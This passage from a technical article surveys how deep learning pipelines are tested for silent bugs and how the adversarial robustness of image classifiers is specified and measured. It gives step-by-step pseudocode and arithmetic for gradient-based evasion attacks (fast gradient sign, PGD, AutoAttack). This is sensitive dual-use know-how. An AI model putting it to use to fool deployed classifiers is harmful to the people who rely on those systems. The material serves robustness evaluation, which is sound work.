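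|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate is zero | 96% | 100% | 89% |
| Optimiser lacks the last layer | 96% | 100% | 5% |
| Half of an input never reaches the network | 96% | 100% | 8% |
| Pictures in a batch influence each other | 65% | 83% | 0% |
| Last layer starts 30 times too large | 0% | 76% | 0% |
| Random switching-off of neurons continues after training | 3% | 73% | 0% |

Gwardys then froze the code and tried it on 191 models from families that had played no part in its development, which is a much better test. It detected 78% of 2,561 planted bugs. A program that monitors the first 100 training steps for symptoms such as exploding gradients detected 48%, an older library of checks 40%, and overfitting one batch 22%. Running one training step detected none. The checks also reported failures on 11 of the 191 models when no bug had been planted. Some were false alarms, but others were correct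 findings, including Hugging Face language models that ignored the mask that marks which parts of a text are padding. The whole set of checks takes about one second for a typical model.

Planted bugs are easier to find than real ones. Gwardys also went through 28 PyTorch bugs that other researchers had reproduced from Stack Overflow. Thirteen crashed the program, so they can be noticed without a tool, and six were questions rather than bugs. The other nine were silent. A check on the model and one batch could detect only three of them, and torchtest2 flagged all three. In a separate collection of 18 silent training errors, such a check could again detect only three. The others were in places that no test of the network covers, such as the training loop, the data loader, the compiler or the transfer of data between processors. One program, for example, shuffled the pictures and the labels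 independently. All six checks can pass on that program, because the network itself works correctly and can memorise a batch of wrong labels.

Most of those other places need unit tests written for the particular pipeline. Once a training run goes wrong, some tools are designed to locate the fault from the run's records.

### Checking the library against itself

All these checks assume that the library does its arithmetic correctly, but sometimes it doesn't. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks*, studied 308 resolved bugs in DeepSpeed, Megatron-LM and Colossal-AI, three libraries that spread the training of large language models over many processors. The most common symptoms included crashes and programs that ran normally but gave wrong results. In one case, DeepSpeed gave different outputs for the same input even with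 a fixed random seed. In another, a data loader in Colossal-AI repeatedly fed the model the same examples. Developers fixed 48% of the bugs by changing ten or fewer lines, and even a small mistake can waste a lot of computing time before anyone notices it.

A tester usually has no independent record of what a library function should return. *Differential testing* works around this by running the same calculation in two ways and comparing the results. The comparison can be between an ordinary processor and a graphics processor, between two libraries, or between the same model before and after a compiler has optimised it. Rounding makes small differences normal, so the method needs a tolerance, and it misses faults whose effect is smaller than that tolerance. It also misses any mistake that both versions share.

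Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, tested how well this works on torch.compile, the part of PyTorch that turns a model into faster code. Of 296 high-priority PyTorch bug reports from one year, 57 concerned compiled models that gave wrong outputs without any error. One such bug kept OLMo, a large language model, from training properly. Li and colleagues collected 77 reproducible bugs of this kind and ran five existing tools on them, which together found 26. The tools found none of the 15 bugs that arise when the compiler records which operations a model performs, and in four of those cases the comparison itself was inadequate. A single comparison before and after compilation can't reveal one of these bugs, because it shows only if the tester runs the compiled model several times with different inputs and notices that the outputs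 are suspiciously alike.

*Metamorphic testing* does not need a second version. According to *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed it in 1998. The tester only needs to know how the output should change when the input changes in a known way, not the correct output for any one input. The sine function, for example, must satisfy f(x) = −f(−x) for every x, so a tester can generate a million values of x and check them all with that one rule.

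For an image classifier, the tester could swap the red and blue values in every training and test picture, along with the matching starting weights. Training should then produce the same loss at every step, apart from rounding. If it doesn't, some part of the code treats the colours differently without the developer's knowledge. Using similar tests, Dwarakanath and colleagues exposed 71% of the bugs they had planted in image classifiers, according to the survey by Zhang and colleagues.

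Mu, Zhai, Fang and colleagues apply the same idea to whole networks. For any two values a and b inside a network, −(a + b)² is never positive, so the activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, always turns it into zero. Their tool ModelMeta multiplies the output of some extra layers by this zero and adds the product to the original network. The larger network should compute the same answer, but the library now has to handle a combination of operations that its own tests may never have covered. Seven of the 31 bugs found this way concerned wasted memory or slow execution, and earlier methods could not detect these seven.

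Even with both methods, there is no general oracle for silent bugs in a library. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) divides such bugs into nine types. Only one type, wrong gradients, has an oracle that works for every function, which is the numerical estimate given above. Three types are disagreements between two ways of running the same code, and comparison detects them only when the disagreement is in the numbers. To detect the other five, which include wrong outputs, misleading messages and errors in saving and reloading a model, the tester has to know what the particular function is for. For example, a tester can check that multiplication gives the same result when its two inputs are swapped. The same check would report a bug in a correct remainder function, which looks similar in code, because the remainder of 5 divided by 3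 is 2 and the remainder of 3 divided by 5 is 3.

### Tests written by language models

Large language models can supply some of this knowledge about individual functions, because they can read documentation and old bug reports. In 2026, several groups used them for *fuzzing*, which means generating many inputs automatically and running the program on each to see whether it fails.

VISTAFUZZ, presented in *Harnessing LLMs for Document-Guided Fuzzing of Python Libraries* (Duan, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026), uses a language model to turn each function's documentation into a precise list of permitted inputs. This is difficult because in 40.1% of the functions one input restricts another, for example when two arrays must have the same shape. When the team switched off the handling of these restrictions, the share of usable tests for such functions fell from over 95% to between 31.6% and 52.8%.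 Across 7,718 functions in twelve libraries, the tool reported 74 problems, of which developers have confirmed 43. It reports only crashes and results that are infinite or "not a number", so it would miss a function that returns 0.7 when the answer is 0.9.

TransFuzz, a tool from Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, targets those cases. A language model reads an old bug report and extracts the faulty function, the conditions that triggered the bug and how someone recognised it. The tool then looks for other functions with a similar purpose, and a language model writes a test with its own oracle for each one. Many of these oracles are wrong, like the one for the remainder function, so further steps check the reasoning against what happened when the test ran. When the team simply asked a language model whether a test had found a real bug, 30.8% of the cases it accepted were real, barely above the 28.2%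 among all cases. With the full procedure, TransFuzz found 79 new bugs in three libraries, including 31 silent bugs in PyTorch. Of those 31, 23 were more than three years old, and comparing results from a CPU and a GPU would have missed 30.

Li and colleagues used a similar approach for the PyTorch compiler. Their tool, AlignGuard, uses a language model to alter existing tests so that they resemble the situations in which earlier compiler bugs appeared. It found 23 new silent bugs. PyTorch's developers confirmed all of them and marked 14 as high priority.

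A language model can also look for bugs without running any code. PHOENIX, which Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *Rise From The Ashes*, follows arrays through PyTorch's source code from the Python layer that users see to the C++ layer that does the computation. It looks for places where the C++ layer relies on a condition that nothing has checked. The tool found 31 new bugs, and the language-model fuzzers that Yang and colleagues ran for comparison missed 30 of them. PyTorch's developers have accepted 20 of the team's fixes.

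These counts show that widely used libraries still contain silent bugs, some of them years old, but not how many remain. The best available indication is that the five older tools found 26 out of 77, and that figure covers only one compiler. A tester can at least check an important measurement by repeating it on a different type of processor or with the compiler switched off.

### A wrong pixel range that weakens the model

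Some faults in the code lower robustness, and these are usually much easier to find in the code than in the model. Wrong pixel encoding is among the most frequent preprocessing faults that Humbatova and colleagues list. The constructed example below shows the effect it could have.

A team trains the CIFAR-10 classifier on adversarial examples. Before each training step, a routine searches for the worst change to each picture that alters no pixel value by more than epsilon, which is set to 8/255, and the network learns from the altered pictures. The routine expects pixel values between 0 and 1. Later, a developer speeds up the data loader by leaving the values between 0 and 255 and moves the rescaling into the network's first layer. The developer updates the routine's lower and upper limits for pixel values but forgets to rescale epsilon.

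The routine now changes each value by at most 8/255, about 0.031, on a scale that runs to 255. This is about a thirtieth of one grey level, but the team wanted eight levels. In the truck classifier from earlier, the intended change moved the score by 0.96, and the faulty one moves it by 0.96/255, or less than 0.004. The network therefore trains on effectively unaltered pictures and becomes an ordinary classifier.

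All six checks pass. The shapes are right, the loss starts near 2.303, the gradients agree with the estimates, the network memorises a batch, every weight moves, and the pictures do not affect each other. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures somewhat, so clean accuracy may even be higher than expected, and the team could easily take this for good news.

An attack on the finished model would show that something is wrong. Ordinary networks tend to fail almost completely under a strong attack at 8/255, while an adversarially trained one should still classify many pictures correctly. But the attack comes only after training, and adversarial training with ten search steps per picture needs about eleven times as many gradient computations as ordinary training. A low score also doesn't show that the pixel range is the cause, since the search might have too few steps,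 the network might be too small, or there might be too little data.

A unit test finds the fault in well under a second. It runs one picture through the routine, rescales both versions to the range from 0 to 1, and compares the largest difference with epsilon:

largest |altered value − original value| = 8/255 ≈ 0.0314

With the fault, the test returns about 0.00012 and fails. The test needs no trained model, and its error message can identify the routine responsible. It should do its own rescaling instead of reusing the pipeline's functions, or the same mistake may be on both sides of the comparison. Separate code is even more important for the attack on the finished model. If the team reuses the faulty routine there, the attack will barely alter the pictures, and a fragile model's measured robust accuracy will be almost as high as its clean accuracy.

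### What stays hidden when every check passes

Even if the team repairs the pixel range, tests every function in the pipeline and finds no bugs in the library with the tools above, the labels may still be incorrect, or the pictures may differ from those that users will send. The inference code may also prepare pictures differently from the training code, and these checks would miss that because none of them runs the inference code.

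The checks are also run before the network has been trained. In most of its trials, torchtest2 checked networks with random weights, and even overfitting one batch gives little information about the weights at the end of a full training run. Running the same program from different starting weights also produces different fitted models, which no test of the shared code can distinguish.

Two training programs might differ only in their loss, with one minimising the average loss over the training pictures and the other minimising the adversarial loss. If the developers have written both correctly, both start with a loss near 2.303 and pass every check in this section. Yet an attacker can fool the first program's model almost at will, while the second program's model withstands most attacks at 8/255. To tell them apart, the tester has to examine the fitted models and choose an epsilon, a number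 that appears nowhere in the first program.

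## Stating what the model must withstand

The requirement "the classifier must be robust" is too vague to test. A tester needs to list the changes the classifier must withstand and set the share of pictures on which it must withstand them.

### Perturbation sets and robust accuracy

Testers usually describe the allowed changes with a *norm*, a formula that gives the size of a change as one number. Take a picture x, stored as n pixel values between 0 and 1, and an altered version x′. The *L-infinity norm* of the change is the largest change to any single value, so the perturbation set is

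S(x) = every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i

The *L2 norm* is the straight-line distance between the two pictures, which adds up the changes to all the values:

S(x) = every x′ with √(Σ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)²) ≤ ε

In both cases the altered values must also stay between 0 and 1, or x′ would not be a picture.

The two norms allow different changes. With an L2 epsilon of 0.5, an attacker can change one value of a CIFAR-10 picture by half the full range, or all 3,072 values by about 0.009 of the range, a little over two grey levels each. With an L-infinity epsilon of 8/255, no value can change by more than eight grey levels, but all of them can change that much at once, for an L2 distance of 1.74. Neither set of allowed changes contains the other, so an epsilon is meaningful only if the tester also names the norm.

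Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that the model labels correctly at every point of the perturbation set:

robust accuracy = (1/N) × Σ min over x′ in S(xᵢ) of [f(x′; w) = yᵢ]

The square bracket is 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong, so a picture counts as wrong if the model mislabels even one x′ in S(x). Because S(x) includes the unaltered picture, robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. Increasing epsilon can lower robust accuracy or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it.

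No tester can check every x′. At 8/255, each stored pixel value can take up to 17 levels, and the number of possible versions of one CIFAR-10 picture has almost 3,800 digits. Testers therefore run an attack, a program that searches for a bad x′, and count the picture as a survivor if the search fails. The measured share of survivors is an upper estimate, because a better search might have succeeded where this one failed. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) also describes a measure that needs no epsilon, the average distance from a test picture to the nearest altered version that the model gets wrong. It suits a tester who cannot justify a particular limit.

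### What the tester has to choose

Carlini and colleagues call the full statement of conditions a *threat model* and divide it into the attacker's capabilities, knowledge and goals. The US standards agency NIST (2025) uses the same three headings in its taxonomy of attacks. Carlini and colleagues want a threat model even when no attacker exists, because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

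The norm and epsilon define what changes the attacker can make, and they should suit the type of input. For a malware detector that reads yes/no features, the number of changed features is a more natural limit than a distance. The size of the change may not matter, though, because the attacker only needs the altered program to still do its damage.

The conventional L-infinity limit for pictures is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers saw photographs of people next to copies altered by up to 4/255, and did no better than chance at picking out the altered one. Changes of 8/255 are sometimes visible. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) compares changes of this size with ordinary edits using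 LPIPS, a learned measure that is zero for identical pictures and grows as they look less alike. The attacked pictures averaged 0.067, against 0.074 for a crop of two pixels and 0.006 for saving the file again as a high-quality JPEG. On a different set of pictures, *RAID* (2025) reports 0.09 at 8/255, 0.24 at 16/255 and 0.40 at 32/255. A test can use visible changes as long as the label still applies.

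The attacker's knowledge ranges from *white-box*, meaning complete access to the model and any defence around it, to no access at all. This knowledge does not appear in the formula for robust accuracy because it affects only how easily someone finds a bad x′, not whether one exists. A white-box attack is therefore the best way to estimate robust accuracy, and *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reports that it has become the most common choice. A model that withstands white-box attackers also withstands those who know less, but the reverse does not hold. Carlini and colleagues borrow an argument from cryptography that designers should assume the enemy knows how the system works, because such secrets leak. They do allow a defence to keep some values secret, such as random numbers that it draws afresh for every picture.

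Finally, the attacker may want any wrong label or one in particular. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) defines an untargeted adversarial example by f(x′) ≠ y, where y is the true label, and a targeted one by f(x′) = t, where t is the label the attacker wants. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so a model's robust accuracy against a single target is at least as high as its untargeted robust accuracy. Requiring robustness to a single target makes sense when only one mistake matters, such as labelling malware as harmless.

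A complete requirement for the CIFAR-10 classifier might then be that, for at least 60% of pictures drawn at random from the test distribution, the model gives the correct label at every point within an L-infinity distance of 8/255 of the picture. The requirement would assume an attacker who knows the weights and accepts any wrong label.

### Does the label survive the change?

The requirement assumes that an altered picture keeps its original label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, write O(x) for the label that people would give to x. The assumption is then

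O(x′) = O(x) for every x′ in S(x)

If a change within epsilon turns an image of a 3 into an image of a 5, a model that still outputs "3" is wrong, but the test counts it as robust. Tramèr and colleagues call the changed image an *invariance adversarial example*, because the model's output stays the same when the correct label changes.

Choosing epsilon carefully does not remove the problem, because the smallest change that alters the true label differs from picture to picture, and harmless changes can be larger than harmful ones. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the example of a slight rotation, which people hardly notice but which is a large change under any of these norms. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance measure without this defect would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier, since anyone who had it could label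 a new picture by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated the problem on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, with an L-infinity epsilon of 0.4. That limit is large, since at 0.5 an attacker could turn every pixel the same grey and make all digits identical. One network had been proven to keep its correct answer on 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. The team altered digits within that limit so that they looked like other digits, and asked people to label them. The network agreed with people on 60% of the digits altered by a program and 12% of those altered by hand. The proof was valid, but many of the altered digits no longer matched their original labels.

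Changes of 8/255 are more than ten times smaller, and researchers have usually assumed that they don't change the correct label. Fort (2025) disputed this in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The note mainly documents a coding error in another team's attack on a defence that Fort had helped to design. It also presents two pictures, altered within the correct limit, that led the defended model to classify a house as a road and a sea as a mountain. Fort showed both to a lecture audience with a short list of labels to choose from, and most people picked the same wrong label as the model.

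This is weak evidence, since it consists of two pictures chosen by someone with a stake in the defence. The short list of labels is also a problem. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports experiments in which agreement between people and networks on adversarial images depended on the answers people could choose from, and fell to near chance once the researchers controlled for such details.

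Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) examined many more pictures in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255, a record at the time, and kept all 2,629 test pictures on which the attack had succeeded. Three members of the team labelled the altered pictures and then the originals, and were about 25 points less accurate on the altered ones. The team judged 727 of the altered pictures invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of these, most of the labellers made the same mistake as the model. Without the invalid pictures, the model's robust accuracy rises to 79.49%.

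They also estimated that people would label 90.46% of all 10,000 altered pictures correctly, assuming people get every picture right that the model got right. If that estimate is right, the highest score a model can reasonably reach on this benchmark is nearer 90% than 100%. There were only three judges, all from one team, and they also mislabelled roughly one in ten of the original pictures because the pictures are so small. Even so, the result supports Fort's claim that some "successful" attacks at 8/255 change what the picture shows.

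Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, ran a more controlled study with larger changes. Online workers saw each photograph for a fifth of a second and chose among nine kinds of animal. Changes computed on an ordinary network barely affected the answers, even at an L2 distance of 30. Changes of the same size computed on an adversarially trained network moved about 90% of the answers away from the original category. When the team steered pictures towards a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Longer viewing, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference.

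An L2 distance of 30, spread evenly over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, changes each value by almost 20 grey levels, so the study provides little evidence about tests at 4/255. Its important finding is that an attack on a fragile network adds what looks like noise, while an attack on a robust network tends to draw parts of another object. The assumption that attacks preserve the label therefore becomes less safe as models become more robust.

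People may also react to much smaller changes without misreading the picture. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues showed about 390 people per experiment two altered copies of the same photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People had unlimited time to answer. With changes of 2 to 16 levels out of 255, they chose the copy that networks scored as more cat-like slightly but reliably more often. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) found a similar bias in people who had little time to look. A slight preference between two nearly identical copies does not mean that anyone would call either one a cat, so these results don't undermine the test.

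A tester can check the assumption that altered pictures keep their original labels by showing people a sample of the pictures. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people labelled photographs covered with geometric masks and got more than 93% right at every difficulty level, so keeping the original labels was reasonable. The check works best if people can choose from every class and see unaltered pictures for comparison. If some altered pictures are invalid, the tester can report the score with and without them. At 8/255 this correction matters mainly for strong models. In Bartoldson's study, invalid pictures made up about 7% of the test set, far too few to explain why ordinary networks lose nearly all their accuracy under attack.

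A model that meets the requirement can still disagree with people about other pictures. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 pictures to make robust ImageNet classifiers disagree with one another, and 60 people chose between two labels for each picture they saw. Across 17 other robust classifiers, a model agreed with a person 67.3% of the time, whereas two people agreed 81.3% of the time. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary photographs, because the team searched for difficult cases.

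### Fog, blur and other changes without an attacker

Many classifiers will never face an attacker but will certainly meet fog, bad focus and heavily compressed files. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C to test for these. It applies 15 kinds of corruption, among them several types of noise and blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, to ImageNet's validation pictures at five levels of severity. Since some corruptions are harder than others, the benchmark divides a model's error rates by those of AlexNet. For corruption c, with E(s, c) the error rate at severity s,

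CE(c) = Σ E(s, c) of the model / Σ E(s, c) of AlexNet

where both sums run over the five severities. The mean of the 15 values is the model's mCE, and lower is better. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and ResNet-50, a common residual network, scored 76.7%.

An invented example shows why this figure can flatter a model. Suppose a network's error rates in fog are 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70%, and AlexNet's are 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90%. The corruption error is 250/350, or 71%, which looks like a clear improvement. But suppose the network also makes fewer errors on clean pictures, 24% against 44%. Fog then adds the same number of errors to both. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore define a relative version that subtracts the clean error from every term:

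(250 − 5 × 24) / (350 − 5 × 44) = 130/130 = 100%

By this measure the network is no more robust to fog than AlexNet. The results for real models were much the same. From AlexNet to the residual networks, clean accuracy rose considerably while relative robustness hardly changed.

ImageNet-C depends on the corruptions being new to the model, which they aren't for many current models. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that models trained on huge collections of web pictures have already seen many blurred and compressed images, and that their ImageNet-C scores have levelled off. The paper introduces six artificial distortions that rarely occur on the web, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of smaller photographs. Choosing among 16 broad classes, one large model correctly labelled 99.8% of clean pictures but only 45.2% of these mosaics and 24.6% of pictures covered with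 stickers. After further training on the same distortions, it scored 80.6% and 67.4%, so the distorted pictures still contained enough information to identify the object.

Li and colleagues also tested 19 people in a laboratory, across 11,400 trials. The best models matched or beat the best person on most of the distortions, although people still did better on the most severe version of one distortion. People had been far ahead a few years earlier, so "as robust as a person" is no longer a demanding requirement for distortions of this kind.

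### Relations for driving pictures

A steering network returns an angle, and several slightly different angles may all be safe, so there is no exact label for the altered picture to keep. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) dealt with this in DeepTest, a tool that adds rain, fog, blur or small geometric changes to road pictures. They used a metamorphic relation, as testers do for libraries. The simplest rule is that the angle must not change at all, but it would raise an alarm over every harmless wobble. Their actual rule was

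(θ̂ᵢ − θₜᵢ)² ≤ λ × MSE

where θ̂ᵢ is the human-labelled angle for picture i, θₜᵢ is the network's angle for the altered picture, and MSE is the network's average squared error on unaltered pictures. The tester chooses λ. A low value produces false alarms, and a high value lets real errors through. For rain, the tool reported 6,133 errors across three networks at λ = 1, 741 at λ = 5 and 63 at λ = 10.

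At λ = 5 the tool reported 6,339 errors, and the team judged 130 of them to be false alarms after checking them by hand. That rate is low, but it doesn't count errors that the rule missed, and the rule is lenient. Tian and colleagues put the MSE of one network at 0.06, on a scale where 1 stands for 25 degrees. Taken at face value, this lets the network be almost 14 degrees off before the tool reports an error. With an MSE of 0.10, the allowance would be nearly 18 degrees, so a less accurate network gets an easier test. A limit in degrees, set by someone who knows what the car can tolerate, would avoid this.

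Some alterations, such as a large rotation, change the correct angle. To screen them out, the tool excluded any setting of the simple alterations (such as blur, brightness and rotation) at which a network's average error rose well above its usual level. This also excludes settings at which the network really does fail on most pictures.

### When worst-case and average-case tests disagree

Corruption benchmarks measure a model's average accuracy over a list of changes, while robust accuracy depends on the worst change in a set. The results can differ greatly. Models in the LAION-C study averaged around 60% or more on ImageNet-C, while *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that nearly all models without adversarial training fell below 10% under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. The two tests disagree most when failures are rare but easy to search for, as in the truck example, where one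 chosen pattern caused a failure that a million random patterns did not. Carlini and colleagues describe a system that fails once in a billion tries. A million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of catching the failure, but a good attack may find it quickly.

Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a defence against adversarial examples that attackers had already got around still made a network considerably more stable under ordinary changes. Conversely, a model with excellent robust accuracy at 4/255 may fail in fog, because fog shifts many pixel values by far more than four levels and so lies outside the perturbation set.

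The choice of test depends on who or what will alter the pictures. If someone could gain from a wrong answer, the requirement should not use an average, because attackers do not choose their changes at random. If the only threat is the weather, an average is appropriate, but it should weight each condition by how often users will meet it. The mCE gives snow and JPEG compression equal weight, which would not suit an app used in Singapore, where it does not snow. When a rare failure could kill someone, the requirement should include a worst-case test even if nobody is trying to attack the system.

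### How many pictures to test

Suppose a tester attacks 1,000 randomly chosen pictures and the model still labels 300 correctly. The measured robust accuracy is 30%, but another random 1,000 would have given a slightly different figure. The standard error of a share p measured on n pictures is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.3 × 0.7/1,000) ≈ 0.0145

and 1.96 times this gives a 95% margin of about 2.8 points, so the true figure probably lies between 27.2% and 32.8%. With 100 pictures the margin would be 9 points and with 10,000 it would be 0.9, since halving the margin takes four times as many pictures. A model that must reach 30% has therefore not shown that it does by scoring exactly 30%. Even a perfect score leaves some doubt: if all 1,000 pictures survive, the model could still fail on up to 0.3% of pictures in general.

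Reznik and colleagues list two ImageNet classifiers with 60.1% and 62.3% accuracy under AutoAttack on the same 1,000 pictures, a difference of 22 pictures. Each figure has a margin of error of about 3 points, but overlapping margins don't establish a tie here. Both models faced the same pictures, so only those that one model got right and the other got wrong matter for the comparison. If there were 100 such pictures, split 61 to 39, the difference would just pass the usual 95% threshold. If there were 200, split 111 to 89, it could easily be chance. Total accuracy is the same in both cases, so a tester comparing models should keep the result for every picture.

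Testing more pictures does not correct for a weak attack. If the search missed an adversarial example for 50 of the 300 pictures that survived it, the model's robust accuracy on the 1,000 pictures tested is 25%, not the measured 30%. Running the same search on 10,000 pictures would again give about 30%, with a narrower margin of error.

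## Searching for failures with adversarial attacks

The most effective general-purpose searches use the trained network's gradients. An attack program keeps the weights fixed and computes how fast the loss changes with each pixel value, using the same library routine as training. One forward pass gives the loss, and one backward pass gives its gradient for all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture. Measuring the same gradient by changing one value at a time would take more than 3,000 forward passes.

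### One step along the signs

Suppose the model labels picture x correctly, and let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss for pixel value i. For a small change δ, the loss is close to a straight-line estimate:

loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + Σ gᵢ × δᵢ

Under an L-infinity limit, each δᵢ can lie anywhere between −ε and ε, whatever the others do, so the attacker can maximise the terms of the sum one by one. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is +ε, and if it is negative, the best choice is −ε. In one line,

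δᵢ = ε × sign(gᵢ)

and the estimated loss rises by ε × Σ|gᵢ|. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced this attack as the *fast gradient sign method*. The change that turned the truck into a ship has the same form, because the gradient of a weighted sum depends only on its weights. Under an L2 limit all the values share one allowance, so the attacker spends most of it where the gradient is steepest and moves along g itself, scaled to length ε.

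Two inputs are enough to follow the arithmetic. An invented classifier takes two values, a and b, and computes

score = 3a − 2b − 0.25

A positive score means "truck" and a negative one means "ship". At a = b = 0.5 the score is 0.25, so the model correctly predicts "truck". The score falls when a decreases or b increases, so with ε = 0.1 the one-step attack changes the input to a = 0.4 and b = 0.6. The score is then 1.2 − 1.2 − 0.25 = −0.25, and the model predicts "ship".

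This score is exactly linear, so the straight-line estimate has no error and no other change within the limit could lower the score further. A deep network's score can curve on the way to the edge of the perturbation set. Take a second invented classifier with a single input, where raising the input by u gives the score

0.04 − 2u + 20u²

At u = 0 the score is 0.04 and falling, so the one-step attack jumps to u = 0.1. The score there is 0.04 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.04, and the answer is still right. But at u = 0.05 the score is −0.01, so the attack has stepped over a failure.

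### Projected gradient descent

*Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. It also *projects* the picture after every step, which means that it moves any value that has left the perturbation set back to the nearest allowed value. The word "descent" comes from the general method for minimising a function; an attacker uses it to push the loss up. With step size α, the procedure for one picture x with label y is:

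```
repeat for each restart:
    x′ = x + a random change between −ε and ε for every value
    move every value of x′ into the range 0 to 1
    repeat for each step:
        g  = gradient of loss(f(x′; w), y) with respect to x′
        x′ = x′ + α × sign(g)
        move every value of x′ to within ε of x
        move every value of x′ into the range 0 to 1
        if f(x′; w) ≠ y: report x′ as a failure and stop
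report that the search found nothing
```

On the two-input classifier, with ε = 0.1, α = 0.04 and a start at the original point, the steps are:

| Step | a | b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.58 | −0.15 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.25 |

The program above would stop after the second step. If it continued, the third step would reach 0.38 and 0.62, and the projection would bring them back to 0.40 and 0.60.

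Lowering a and raising b by the same amount d lowers the score by 3d + 2d = 5d, so the answer flips once d passes 0.25/5 = 0.05. PGD found its first failure at 0.08. This shows that the model is not robust at ε = 0.1, but not how close the nearest failure is.

The tester chooses the number of steps, the step size and the number of restarts. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) used 20 steps of a quarter of ε each, with three random starts. Twenty steps can cover 5ε, which is enough to cross the 2ε-wide perturbation set more than twice. Restarts help because the loss can have several peaks, and a climb from one starting point may end on a low one. A picture counts as a survivor only if every restart fails.

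With a badly chosen step size, even a long search can miss a failure. On the curved classifier with α = 0.04, the first step reaches u = 0.04, where the score is −0.008 and the answer is wrong. The second reaches u = 0.08, where the score is 0.008 and the answer is right again. The slope there has the opposite sign, so the search alternates between these two points however long it runs. A program that checks only the final position after 20 steps would report no failure, although the search reached one ten times.

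Anyone can confirm a failure that PGD reports by running the model on the saved picture and checking that no pixel value differs from the original by more than ε. There is no comparable check when PGD finds nothing, and it may have missed a failure because of poor settings.

### The four parts of AutoAttack

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) presents AutoAttack, a tool meant to free testers from choosing attack settings. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts the network as robust on a picture only if all four fail.

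Two of the four are versions of *Auto-PGD*, in which the tester chooses only the number of steps. The search begins with a step size of 2ε, wide enough to cross the whole perturbation set, and may halve it at fixed checkpoints. In a run of 100 steps, these come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The program halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the moves since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at an unchanged step size. It then returns to the best point found so far. On the curved classifier, two halvings from u = 0.04 would take the search to u = 0.05, the point with the lowest score. Each move also carries over a quarter of the previous one, which steadies the early steps.

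The two versions use different losses, because cross-entropy can leave an attack with nothing to follow. Its gradient with respect to the picture is

(p − 1) × gradient of the correct class's score + Σ pⱼ × gradient of class j's score

where p is the probability of the correct class and the sum runs over the wrong classes. If p rounds to 1 and every pⱼ rounds to 0, the gradient is exactly zero and the picture does not move. Suppose a network gives three classes the scores 2, 1 and 0, so that p is about 67%. Multiplying all its scores by 200 leaves every label unchanged, but the scores become 400, 200 and 0, and the probabilities of the wrong classes are now too small for 32-bit numbers to hold. The network is no more robust than before, yet PGD with cross-entropy can no longer attack it. This is one form of gradient masking, the condition in which a model's gradients mislead an attack.

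Croce and Hein's second loss, the *difference of logits ratio* (DLR), avoids the problem by dividing out the scale ("logits" are the scores before the network turns them into probabilities):

DLR = −(correct class's score − best wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

For scores of 2, 1 and 0 this is −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = −0.5, and for 400, 200 and 0 it is −200/400, also −0.5. It is positive only when the label is wrong. AutoAttack uses a version that pushes the picture towards one chosen wrong class, and repeats it for the nine wrong classes with the highest scores, which on CIFAR-10 is all of them. Any wrong label counts as a success, even if it isn't the chosen class.

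The choice of loss mattered more than the automatic step size. Across 43 networks trained to resist L-infinity changes, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the strongest ordinary PGD with cross-entropy loss, 54.00% under Auto-PGD with the same loss, and 48.53% under Auto-PGD with the DLR loss.

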